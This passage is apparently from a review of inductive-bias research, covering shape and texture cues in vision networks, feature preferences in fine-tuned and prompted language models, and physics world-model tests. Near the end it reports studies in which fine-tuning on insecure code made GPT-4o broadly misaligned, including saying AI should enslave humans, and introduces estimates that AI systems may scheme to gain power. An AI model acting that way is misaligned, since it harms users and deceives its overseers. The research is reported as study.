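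Their alternative is to weaken one cue in a photograph, leave the others as intact as possible, and measure the loss of accuracy. They chose 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, the form of its parts, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
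- To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any given photograph and chose from a list of written category names. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
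|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

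The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% when the 6-by-6 shuffle broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much of its accuracy after the shuffle, so the architecture alone doesn't determine this reliance either. But some other convolutional networks with modern training still kept less than a quarter of theirs.

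The cues a network relies on also depend on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch, some on medical images and others on aerial and satellite images. Compared with networks for everyday photographs, the medical networks relied more on colour, and the aerial and satellite networks relied more on texture.

The 80% and 28% figures are hard to compare directly because the two alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. They acknowledge both problems in general terms. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both were tested on the same altered images.

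### Why both results can be correct

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when the cues disagree. Suppressing a cue measures how much accuracy depends on it when the others remain. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points if the texture fits and 2 points if the shape fits, then chooses the category with the most points. For a normal cat, "cat" gets 5 points. Without texture it gets 2, and without shape it gets 3. Both scores are higher than any other category's, so suppressing either cue doesn't reduce accuracy. But for a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network chooses "elephant". The network therefore follows texture whenever the two cues conflict, even though it can recognise ordinary cats by shape alone.

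The human results also show that suppressing a cue doesn't measure preference for it. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the 3-by-3 shuffle disrupted global shape. The remaining information was enough to recognise the object, so their high accuracy doesn't show that they have a weak preference for shape.

The two studies also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with global shape, and some of their textures were crowds of objects, such as many bottles side by side. Under the later study's definitions, recognising one of those bottles would count as using local shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that reliance on local shape may explain the earlier results. Their basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when global shape was disrupted, which is the contrast Geirhos and colleagues tested. Both studies are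 therefore consistent with a network that uses mainly local information, whether it is called texture or local shape.

### A reply and a third kind of test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the cue-conflict test is flawed, but they object that Burgert and colleagues, who use suppression instead, don't fully account for low-level texture and still report results as ratios. The objection to ratios has limited force because the 2025 study also gives the accuracies on unaltered images, so readers can calculate the absolute figures.

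The researchers criticize the older test's images and its choice of labels. When 88 people classified images from both benchmarks, they agreed much less about the textures in the older test's cue-conflict images than about those in the new test. The set of permitted labels also affects the score. When convolutional networks could give any label, they identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When restricted to a preselected set of labels, they identified the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias is 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set.

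In the new test, each image isolates one cue. The researchers rank all the network's labels by how strongly it favours them, and average the reciprocal of the correct label's rank:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ

Here N is the number of images. A correct label ranked first contributes 1, ranked second 1/2, and ranked hundredth 1/100. Separate scores for shape and texture show whether a network is good at both or neither, which the older ratio does not show. For example, when Kim and colleagues stored ResNets' numbers with less and less precision, the cue-conflict test indicated a growing preference for shape, even though the networks were becoming less sensitive to both cues.

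Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's total sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the older test. This supports Burgert and colleagues, but we can't tell from equal sensitivities which cue the model would follow when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also selected categories and images whose cues were easy to recognise and roughly balanced, which partly explains a result near one half.

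### Vision transformers and models trained with text

Vision transformers are often said to rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. The suppression results give this little support, since ViT and the ResNet-50 with modern training kept similar shares of their accuracy in all four conditions. CLIP came closest to people. It had the same number of parameters as ViT, so the difference between the two models probably comes from training.

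Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text is the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) offers some support, because networks trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape on a small cue-conflict dataset. But CLIP models also train on far more images than ImageNet contains, so a comparison with ViT can't separate the effect of text from the effect of more varied images.

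The results for these models also depend on the test. Kim and colleagues examined three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They found a statistically significant shape preference in only one version with the cue-conflict test, but in all three with the new test. Both tests showed a shape preference in all three versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without captions, so a network can evidently acquire this preference without text.

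## Biases that pretraining adds

Language models, like image classifiers, acquire biases during pretraining, and researchers can measure these biases with small, ambiguous training sets. A pretrained model can learn from these sets through fine-tuning, which changes its weights, or by reading the examples in a prompt, which doesn't.

### Recognising a feature and relying on it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden words, to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Sentences in the second class had neither property, although they had an "-ing" verb in a subordinate clause. The model could fit the data with a linguistic rule, by finding the main verb and checking its form, or with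 a surface rule, by just checking for "the". Each test sentence had only one of the two properties.

The researchers paired four linguistic features with five surface features, which gave 20 such tasks. Their linguistic bias score is the correlation between the model's answers and those of the linguistic rule. It is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule and −1 for one that always follows the surface rule. If both classes are equally common and the model errs equally often on each, the score is

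2p − 1

where p is the proportion of agreement with the linguistic rule. A model that agrees with that rule on 75% of the test sentences scores 0.5.

A model might follow the surface rule only because it can't recognise the linguistic feature. To rule this out, Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on unambiguous tasks and discarded results for features that model couldn't learn. Most models passed these controls for most features, even with little pretraining.

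Yet the 12 models the researchers pretrained themselves, on 1 million to 1 billion words, mostly followed surface rules. Only the publicly released RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, showed a linguistic preference with any regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Models therefore needed far more pretraining data to prefer linguistic features than to recognise them.

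The researchers then measured how easily they could change a surface preference by replacing a few training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when these sentences made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched at 0.3% to 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched.

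The preference also depended on the pair of features. Most models favoured a linguistic feature over sentence length, but they strongly preferred title case to a linguistic feature. The models also differed in more than the amount of training text. The researchers chose network sizes to suit each amount, and RoBERTa-base was trained on news and web pages as well as the Wikipedia and book text used for the other models.

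### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test that used prompts with 16 labelled examples and changed no weights. In one case, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. A positive restaurant review shows which rule the model uses, because its label would be 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic.

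In January 2023, researchers tested the original version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and a version that had also had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. Both strongly favored sentiment over features such as length or punctuation. On tasks about pairs of sentences, the original tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while the tuned version relied on meaning. Neither showed a clear preference between a comment's toxicity and features such as the religion it mentioned. The two versions also had different pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not fully explain the difference in their results.

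Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature or the other. The table shows how often, on average, the models' outputs matched the intended feature. The "standard" feature is the one each dataset was made for, such as toxicity. Its averages exclude the sentiment tasks, where the models already preferred it.

| Change to the prompt | Standard feature, original GPT-3 | Standard feature, tuned GPT-3 | Alternative feature, original GPT-3 | Alternative feature, tuned GPT-3 |
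|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Descriptive labels, such as "short" and "long" | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some unambiguous examples | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction helped the tuned model much more than the original. Explanations worked better than unambiguous examples at steering the tuned model towards the alternative feature, but even with explanations it agreed with that feature only 64.3% of the time. Neither instructions nor unambiguous examples removed its preference for sentiment over punctuation. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies.

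A model's preference can also depend on whether it learns from a prompt or through training. Suppose red squares belong to class A, while blue squares and blue circles belong to class B. The rule "red things are A" puts a red circle in A. Comparing a red circle with the examples gives no clear answer, because it shares its colour with the red squares in A and its shape with the blue circles in B.

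In *Transformers Generalize Differently from Information Stored In Context vs In Weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers trained on artificial data relied more on rules when generalising from their training data, and more on comparison when generalising from examples in the prompt. Language models pretrained on ordinary text used rules for examples in the prompt too, and larger models did so more. When the researchers pretrained small transformers on data with a similar rule-like structure, these also became more rule-based. The way a model generalises from a prompt is therefore partly a bias it acquires in pretraining.

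In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models given new facts in a prompt with models fine-tuned on the same facts. The models generally drew more inferences, such as reversing a stated relation, from facts in the prompt than from facts learned by fine-tuning. A fine-tuning test may therefore miss a generalisation that the same model would make from a prompt.

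### Looking for Newton in a network trained on orbits

Features such as "contains the word *the*" are narrow. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* examines whether a model is biased toward functions that fit a whole world model. A world model here is a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.

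The researchers label each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled move sequences, and repeat this with 100 different datasets. A random labelling doesn't determine the label of a board that the model hasn't seen, so they don't score accuracy. They look at pairs of inputs x and x′ and compare the predictions m(x) and m(x′) of the fine-tuned models:

R = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ have the same state)

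D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ have different states)

A model that always answers 0 has a perfect R but the worst possible D, so both scores are needed. The researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer pretrained on 20 million Othello games almost always predicted a legal move, but it scored only 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, pretraining had not given the transformer a preference for functions of the board. In a simpler game, where the state is one of five positions on a line, a pretrained LSTM scored higher than a pretrained transformer on both measures, which fits the LSTMs' advantage at state tracking.

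A model with a low score may still have learned something useful about the board from pretraining. When the researchers trained the models to predict which player had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that hadn't been pretrained. Across architectures, models with better scores for R and D tended to do better on such tasks. But pretraining improved the transformer's performance on this task without improving either score.

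The orbit experiment used a transformer with 109 million parameters, pretrained on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then fine-tuned it on forces, which follow Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to work out the law implied by the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

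As a comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. Its predictions led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were sufficient for a learner that already had the right variables. This comparison doesn't show how a network would do if it had learned the same physics in a different form.

The researchers also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of those times, but did not label the force values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models have surely read about Newton's law, so they probably failed to connect it with the numbers. But the test used only five solar systems and one way of asking, so it can't rule out that the models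 had difficulty with the calculation instead.

### Changing the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original training method made Newton's mechanics hard to learn. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token with random initial values, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. In the released model, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from a token's values explained only 86% of the variation. This imprecision in position would also make the network's distance calculations imprecise.

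Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to past positions during training, so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They also varied the number of past positions that a network could use. Two are enough in principle, because for a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is proportional to the force per unit of mass. A network that sees two positions has to work out something like the acceleration. One that sees 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and continue the curve.

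To find out which method the networks used, the researchers tried to predict the relevant quantities from the networks' internal activity, using linear formulas. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in those quantities the best formulas explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

The networks that could use more positions favored Kepler's description, and they also predicted orbits more accurately than the networks that favored Newton's. On this evidence, the preference for Kepler's description comes partly from how many positions a network can use, which engineers choose before training.

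But the new task was easier because every planet in these data orbited a sun of the same mass. The pull on a planet depended only on its position, so the network never had to infer a mass. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test. Their result shows that force can be read from a network's activity, but not whether the network would use force to extend a small new dataset.

### Changing the test

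Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They instead keep a network's weights fixed and train only a linear formula to read physical quantities from its activity. In some tests on unfamiliar conditions, the formula's predictions correlated with the true values at more than 0.90, while the correlation for methods that changed the network fell to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass.

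Fine-tuning doesn't always do this damage. In a simulation of a turbulent gas, full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.81 with the true energy, compared with 0.83 for the linear formula. Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. For a simulated supernova, a network that had failed to learn the dynamics still gave fairly accurate energies after fine-tuning, apparently because it learned them from the new data.

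The finding about orbits, read from fixed weights, counts against the strong claim that the network never learned any physics. It is weaker evidence against the fine-tuning result, because a network may contain information about speed and distance but not use it when learning a new task. Such a network has no bias towards functions of those quantities, which is what the fine-tuning test was designed to measure. Warstadt and colleagues found the same gap in models that could recognise the main verb but relied on the word "the".

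A model can also fail the test because it is biased toward a different set of functions. In Othello, two boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, and telling them apart does little to help a network predict moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that the transformer's D was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, so it was more likely to treat boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Some of its apparent failure is a bias toward a coarser description of the game, which the evaluator found only by adding that description as a candidate.

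Candidates are harder to choose for orbits. The original test used linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. An ellipse and a planet's place on it can carry much of the same information, but a function that is linear in one description may be complicated in the other. A network that represented orbits by their ellipses could fail this test and still encode a great deal about how planets move.

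### Installing a bias with earlier data

Researchers can also try to create a bias deliberately by choosing what a network learns first. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained transformers on formal languages, which are strings of symbols generated by exact rules, before training them on English. Languages with nested dependencies, like matching brackets, helped most. With a third fewer training tokens in total, a model with 1 billion parameters reached the same loss on English as one trained only on English, and did better on grammar tests. The brief training on symbols helped more than the same amount of extra English. The later child-sized experiments agree only partly, because bracket training gave small and uneven gains there.

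English and a bracket language share structure but no words. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a preference for hierarchical rules depends on shared words. They used verb agreement in sentences such as "Dogs on the donkey play", where the verb should agree with "dogs" under the hierarchical rule and with "donkey" under the linear rule. They first trained a small GPT-2 on English, German, Russian or Japanese, with or without sentences that support the hierarchical rule, and then on English text with such sentences removed. In the second stage they froze the internal layers, so that only the values representing each token could change.

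The table shows how many percentage points the evidence in the first language added to accuracy on English agreement. In the last two columns, the researchers replaced most or all of the shared tokens with new ones in the second stage, so that even "the" became a new word.

| First language | All shared tokens kept | 1,000 shared tokens kept | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
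| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The effect was small even from English to English, where accuracy rose from 56.0% to 61.5%, and it almost disappeared without shared tokens. If the first stage had produced a general preference for hierarchical rules, that preference should have carried over to a language with the same grammar and new words. The networks seem instead to have learned something tied to particular words, though 1,000 of those words were enough to transfer it. A second test, with fewer sentences taken from real text, confirmed the effect only for English. Each condition had three seeds, and the results may not hold for ordinary training, where all the layers keep changing.

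*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that small transformers failed to acquire a word-learning bias. They were trained on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the invented words after "a" stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. Each noun always went with one shape, while colour and texture varied. A learner could conclude that new nouns will also go with one shape each, as the toddlers in Smith and colleagues' experiment did. All the models matched the trained nouns with their shapes in a two-way choice, but for new nouns they chose the right shape only 50% to 52% of the time.

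This result is weaker evidence than it looks. As Cacioli describes the test, the model saw a new noun without any example of the object and had to choose between two shapes. Nothing connected the noun with either shape, so even a learner with a perfect shape bias would also be right half the time. The toddlers, and the networks that Feinman and Lake trained, first saw one example of the new object.

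In a more informative test, Cacioli trained models on two groups of nouns, one with fixed shapes and one with fixed textures. For the texture nouns, the models chose the right texture at least 98% of the time when the sentence had its usual wording, but only 14% to 24% when given the noun alone. They had apparently learned which kind of word fits a sentence pattern, or acquired a general preference for shape words, without learning that some nouns go with textures.

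### Narrow and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning data can also be ambiguous about how widely a behaviour should apply. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. These examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user". Asking the model questions unrelated to programming can show which rule it learned.

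On a selected set of such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. How the model generalised therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code.

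A broad result might simply mean that the model can't learn the narrow rule. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tested this with models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. They added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

loss = misfit to the harmful medical advice + λ × change in answers on other subjects

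where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With it, the models learned to give harmful medical advice and stayed well behaved elsewhere. They could learn the narrow rule, but without the penalty they learned the broad one.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the changes inside the model that produce each behaviour. The broad change reached a lower loss on the medical data for its size, and its loss rose less when the researchers randomly disturbed it. By these measures, a rule is simple if a small, stable change to an existing model produces it, so the simplicity bias is relative to that model. The two rules also did not fit the data equally well at every size of change, so this is a less pure test of preference than one in which both rules fit perfectly.

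The broad change also had more effect on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text. This suggests that pretraining had already made a general distinction between harmful and harmless behaviour more useful to the model than one that applied only to medicine. To confirm that pretraining is the cause, researchers would have to vary the pretraining data and repeat the same fine-tuning, as Warstadt and colleagues did with RoBERTa.

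## Does a model have a bias apart from the test?

Wilson and Frank added a third rule to Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment and chose new test strings, but kept the same architecture, four training strings and training settings. These changes led researchers to attribute a different bias to transformers. Reversals like this suggest that a bias may belong to a model and a test together, not to the model alone.

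### The argument for relativity

The argument has four premises:

1. Every finite training set fits many rules, and infinitely many if there are infinitely many possible inputs.
2. A test can distinguish two rules only if they give different answers to at least one of its items.
3. The verdict depends on the score that turns a model's answers into a number.
4. The answers depend on how the researchers trained the model.

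If all this is right, "architecture X has bias Y" is incomplete, like "Lyon is 400 kilometres away" without a starting point. Nobody can judge whether the claim about X is true until someone specifies the candidate rules, the test items, the score and the training procedure.

In the three-bit example, eight functions fit the five training examples. Testing only the input 111 divides them into four that output 1 and four that output 0. A learner that answers 1 could be following any of the four that output 1, and copying the first bit is only one of them. When there are infinitely many inputs, no finite test can narrow the possibilities to a single function, so the result always applies to a group of functions, even if the evaluator names the group after its most familiar member.

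To illustrate the premise about scores, suppose an evaluator trains a network from ten random seeds and tests each run on items with two possible answers, where rules A and B always disagree. Three runs give rule A's answer every time. The other seven give rule B's answer on 90% of the items and rule A's on 10%. Average agreement with rule A is then (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.1)/10 = 0.37.

| Score | Rule A | Rule B |
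|---|---|---|
| Fraction of perfect agreement | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average proportion of agreement | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Share of runs with at least 90% agreement | 0.30 | 0.70 |

By the fraction of perfect agreement, the network prefers rule A. By the other two scores, it prefers rule B.

Which rule has the shorter description length depends on how confident the networks are. Suppose that every run gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it chooses, and that the sender transmits all the test answers in one block. Rule A's answers then take an average of 2.9 nats per item and rule B's take 1.7, so B has the shorter description. If the three runs that follow rule A instead give their answers a probability of 0.999999, rule A's answers still take 2.9 nats but rule B's take 4.5, so A now has the shorter description even though no run has changed its answers.

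These scores are all correct. An engineer who needs a network that never departs from rule A should use the fraction of runs with perfect agreement, because it shows how often training produces such a network. Someone who has to predict one answer from a randomly chosen run should use the average. But the average hides the difference between two kinds of run, as it did in the question-formation experiments whose results had two peaks. If the evaluator publishes each run's agreement separately, readers can calculate all three rows of the table and need only disagree about which row matters.

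### The realist reply

The claim that a model's bias is relative to a test has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, a model has no bias apart from a test. In the weak version it does, but each test measures only a small part of it.

A realist will object to the strong reading on the grounds that the evaluator changes only the description of the model. Adding the counting rule to the list of candidates did not alter any network's weights. The transformers in the original study would have produced some output for the string abaaa if anyone had tested them on it. Bencomo and colleagues define inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence which solutions a network discovers, and those factors exist before anyone writes a test.

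The reply can be made precise. Fix the entire training procedure, including the architecture, the distribution of starting weights, the optimiser, the objective and the number of steps. Every dataset D then has a definite distribution over functions:

D ↦ P(f | D)

P(f | D) is the probability, over random seeds, that training on dataset D produces a network that computes the function f. A learner has such a probability for every dataset and function, whether or not anyone examines it.

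The map from datasets to probabilities over functions is also far too large to examine in full. With three-bit inputs, each of the eight inputs can be missing from the dataset, labelled 0 or labelled 1, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 datasets without repeated or contradictory examples. For each dataset, the map assigns a probability to each of the 256 functions, which makes about 1.7 million probabilities. With ten-bit inputs there are about 10⁴⁸⁸ datasets. An experiment with one ambiguous training set covers only one of these datasets, and its test items show only which group of functions the learned function belongs to.

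This map also separates two kinds of dependence that the relativity argument treats as one. The training procedure determines the map itself, while the candidate rules, the test items and the score affect how researchers summarise it. For this reason, Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, treat the learning rate and the initialisation as part of the learner, and say that their measure of bias should change with them. If a one-layer transformer counts and a two-layer one follows a hierarchical rule, the findings don't conflict, because they concern different learners.

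One problem with the claim that "transformers have a counting bias" is that it is too general. An architecture alone does not determine what function a model learns from its training data. The claim covers a large family of learners that share the architecture, and it could be true of all of them, most of them, or only the one that someone tested.

The strong reading also leaves no room for mistakes. On that reading, transformers are hierarchical relative to one test and count relative to another, so both studies are right and the later one corrected nothing. But calling transformers hierarchical implied a prediction about strings such as abaaa, and that prediction failed. Evaluators can also be surprised, as Li and colleagues were when their networks followed a rule that nobody had listed.

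The weak reading survives these objections, but the relativist is still partly right. Two evaluators could know the learner's whole map from training data to functions and still disagree about whether to call the learner "hierarchical", because that word covers a group of functions and the map does not specify which functions belong in the group.

### Grue, and what counts as the same generalisation

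In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how much depends on such groupings. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

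Which of the two hypotheses is simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. "Grue" can seem contrived because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. Goodman answered this objection by adding a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

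The same problem affects the question of whether a network applies "the same rule" to new inputs. A network might output the central symbol of nine-symbol strings, as in training, and the rarest symbol of strings of any other length. Most people would say that it switches from the hierarchical rule to counting. But if we define the "cenrare" symbol as the central one in strings of nine and the rarest one in all others, the network outputs the cenrare symbol every time, and the hierarchical rule is the one that switches when the length changes.

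Published studies disagree about descriptions in a similar way, although nobody would use this word in a paper. The image studies, for example, disagreed over what to call texture and what to call local shape.

Goodman's puzzle offers little support for the strong reading. The network gives the same answer to the same string whatever vocabulary the evaluator prefers. It also isn't neutral between vocabularies. A network that receives an emerald's colour but not the date can't learn to predict green in one period and blue in the other, because it can't tell the periods apart. One that receives the date can learn this, but only if training gives the date some influence on the output. The puzzle does show that the claim "the model generalised the same rule" always depends on someone's view of which inputs are alike.

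A description can predict a learner's conclusions without describing how the learner works, so its success doesn't show that the network itself uses the same vocabulary. *On the hazards of relating representations and inductive biases* (2023) makes this point about people. Some models predict human behaviour well by assuming that people make inferences over logical formulas or programs, and researchers have taken this success as evidence that people think in a language with a similar structure. The commentary objects that this infers a representation from a bias. Similarly, a transformer with a counting bias needn't contain anything like a counter.

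### Doing without a list of rules

Another response to the relativity argument is to let the learner supply the functions. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham do this with two networks. The outer network gives every input a label, which defines a function. The learner under study trains on about 30 of these labelled inputs and predicts the labels of the rest. The researchers then adjust the outer network so that the learner's errors shrink, restart the learner and repeat. Eventually the outer network arrives at a function that the learner generalises well from a few examples. What the outer network minimises is

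L = Σᵢ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² + mismatch between the labels and a uniform spread from −1 to 1

where zᵢ is the outer network's label for test input i and ẑᵢ is the learner's prediction. Without the second term, the outer network would simply give every input the same label, since nothing is easier to generalise than a constant.

To find further functions, the researchers trained more outer networks and penalised each for overlapping with the functions already found. They checked the method on a learner whose bias they could work out mathematically. Theory predicted that this learner would find slowly varying waves on a sphere easiest, followed by faster ones. The first three functions the method found overlapped 96% with the predicted set, and the next three overlapped 91% with their predicted set.

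A model of part of the fruit fly's brain shows the method's advantage over a fixed set of tasks. Zavitz and colleagues had earlier tested networks with the fly's pattern of connections on such a set, and found that grouped connections made a network extend what it learned about one input to others in the same group. Dorrell and colleagues found this effect only when they also required the connections from the inputs to be positive. They agree with Zavitz and colleagues' conclusions in this case, but point out that a fixed set of tasks can mislead simply because it is incomplete.

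No list of rules goes into this method, but several other choices do:

- Someone has to choose the inputs. The learner's training and test inputs come from the same source, so the method doesn't directly show what happens on unfamiliar kinds of input, which is where candidate rules usually separate.
- The uniform spread of labels excludes functions that give one answer almost everywhere, such as a rule with rare exceptions.
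- The penalty on overlap keeps similar functions off the list. If two rules with outputs of +1 and −1 agree on 80% of inputs, the average product of their outputs is 0.6, whereas the penalty pushes it towards zero. Rules that fit the same ambiguous training set often agree on a large share of inputs, so finding one of them would tend to exclude the other.
- Squared error treats one large mistake as worse than several small ones.

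Researchers also have to interpret the resulting functions. When the learner was a small convolutional network and the inputs were handwritten zeros and ones, the outer network rediscovered the distinction between the two digits, with 99% of images on the expected side. People recognise that function at once because they already have words for it, but they may have none for an arbitrary function of images. Dorrell and colleagues call interpretation the most fundamental challenge for their method.

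#### Ranking functions by a kernel

The mathematical prediction in their check came from a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) for how similar a learner takes two inputs to be. In kernel regression, a learner converts each input into a fixed set of features and fits a linear formula to them, and the kernel measures similarity between those features. The functions that such a learner finds easy are solutions of

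∫ k(x, x′) v(x′) dp(x′) = λ v(x)

where p is the distribution of the inputs. Each solution v is called an eigenfunction, and λ is its eigenvalue. The larger the eigenvalue, the fewer examples the learner needs to reach a given error. This gives a complete ranking, and the similarity measure comes from the learner, which seems to answer Goodman as well.

But the equation depends on the input distribution p, which somebody has to choose. Take inputs of two bits, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and a learner whose features are the bits themselves, so that k(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. If all four inputs are equally common, x₁, x₂ and every other weighted sum of the two are eigenfunctions with an eigenvalue of 1, so the learner isn't biased toward any of them. If the two bits instead agree in 90% of inputs, the eigenfunctions become x₁ + x₂, with an eigenvalue of 1.8, and x₁ − x₂, with an eigenvalue of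 0.2. This change in p makes the learner appear strongly biased toward the sum.

The learner is the same in both cases. Given the same training examples, it makes the same predictions, because those depend only on the kernel, the examples and any penalty on large weights. Only the summary, an average over inputs, has changed, so this is an especially clear case of the weak reading.

Kernels also apply to few modern systems, since most networks change their features during training. When features change, a network's error on the sum of two functions need not equal the sum of its errors on each, so a list of eigenfunctions no longer accounts for every target. For very wide networks, researchers can use an approximation called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *QAPR 4 inductive biases*, a review of research on the subject, says that the NTK makes it easy to compare how networks treat functions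 of different frequencies, but very hard to discuss concepts such as values or deception. Much of the discussion of candidate biases is therefore about frequency.

### Counting possible AI systems

The same issues arise in a dispute about whether future AI systems will scheme, meaning that they behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put his subjective probability of scheming at about 25% for a model trained with standard pretraining and human feedback on varied, long tasks. He assumed that the model would be somewhat better than humans, pursue goals coherently and understand its situation.

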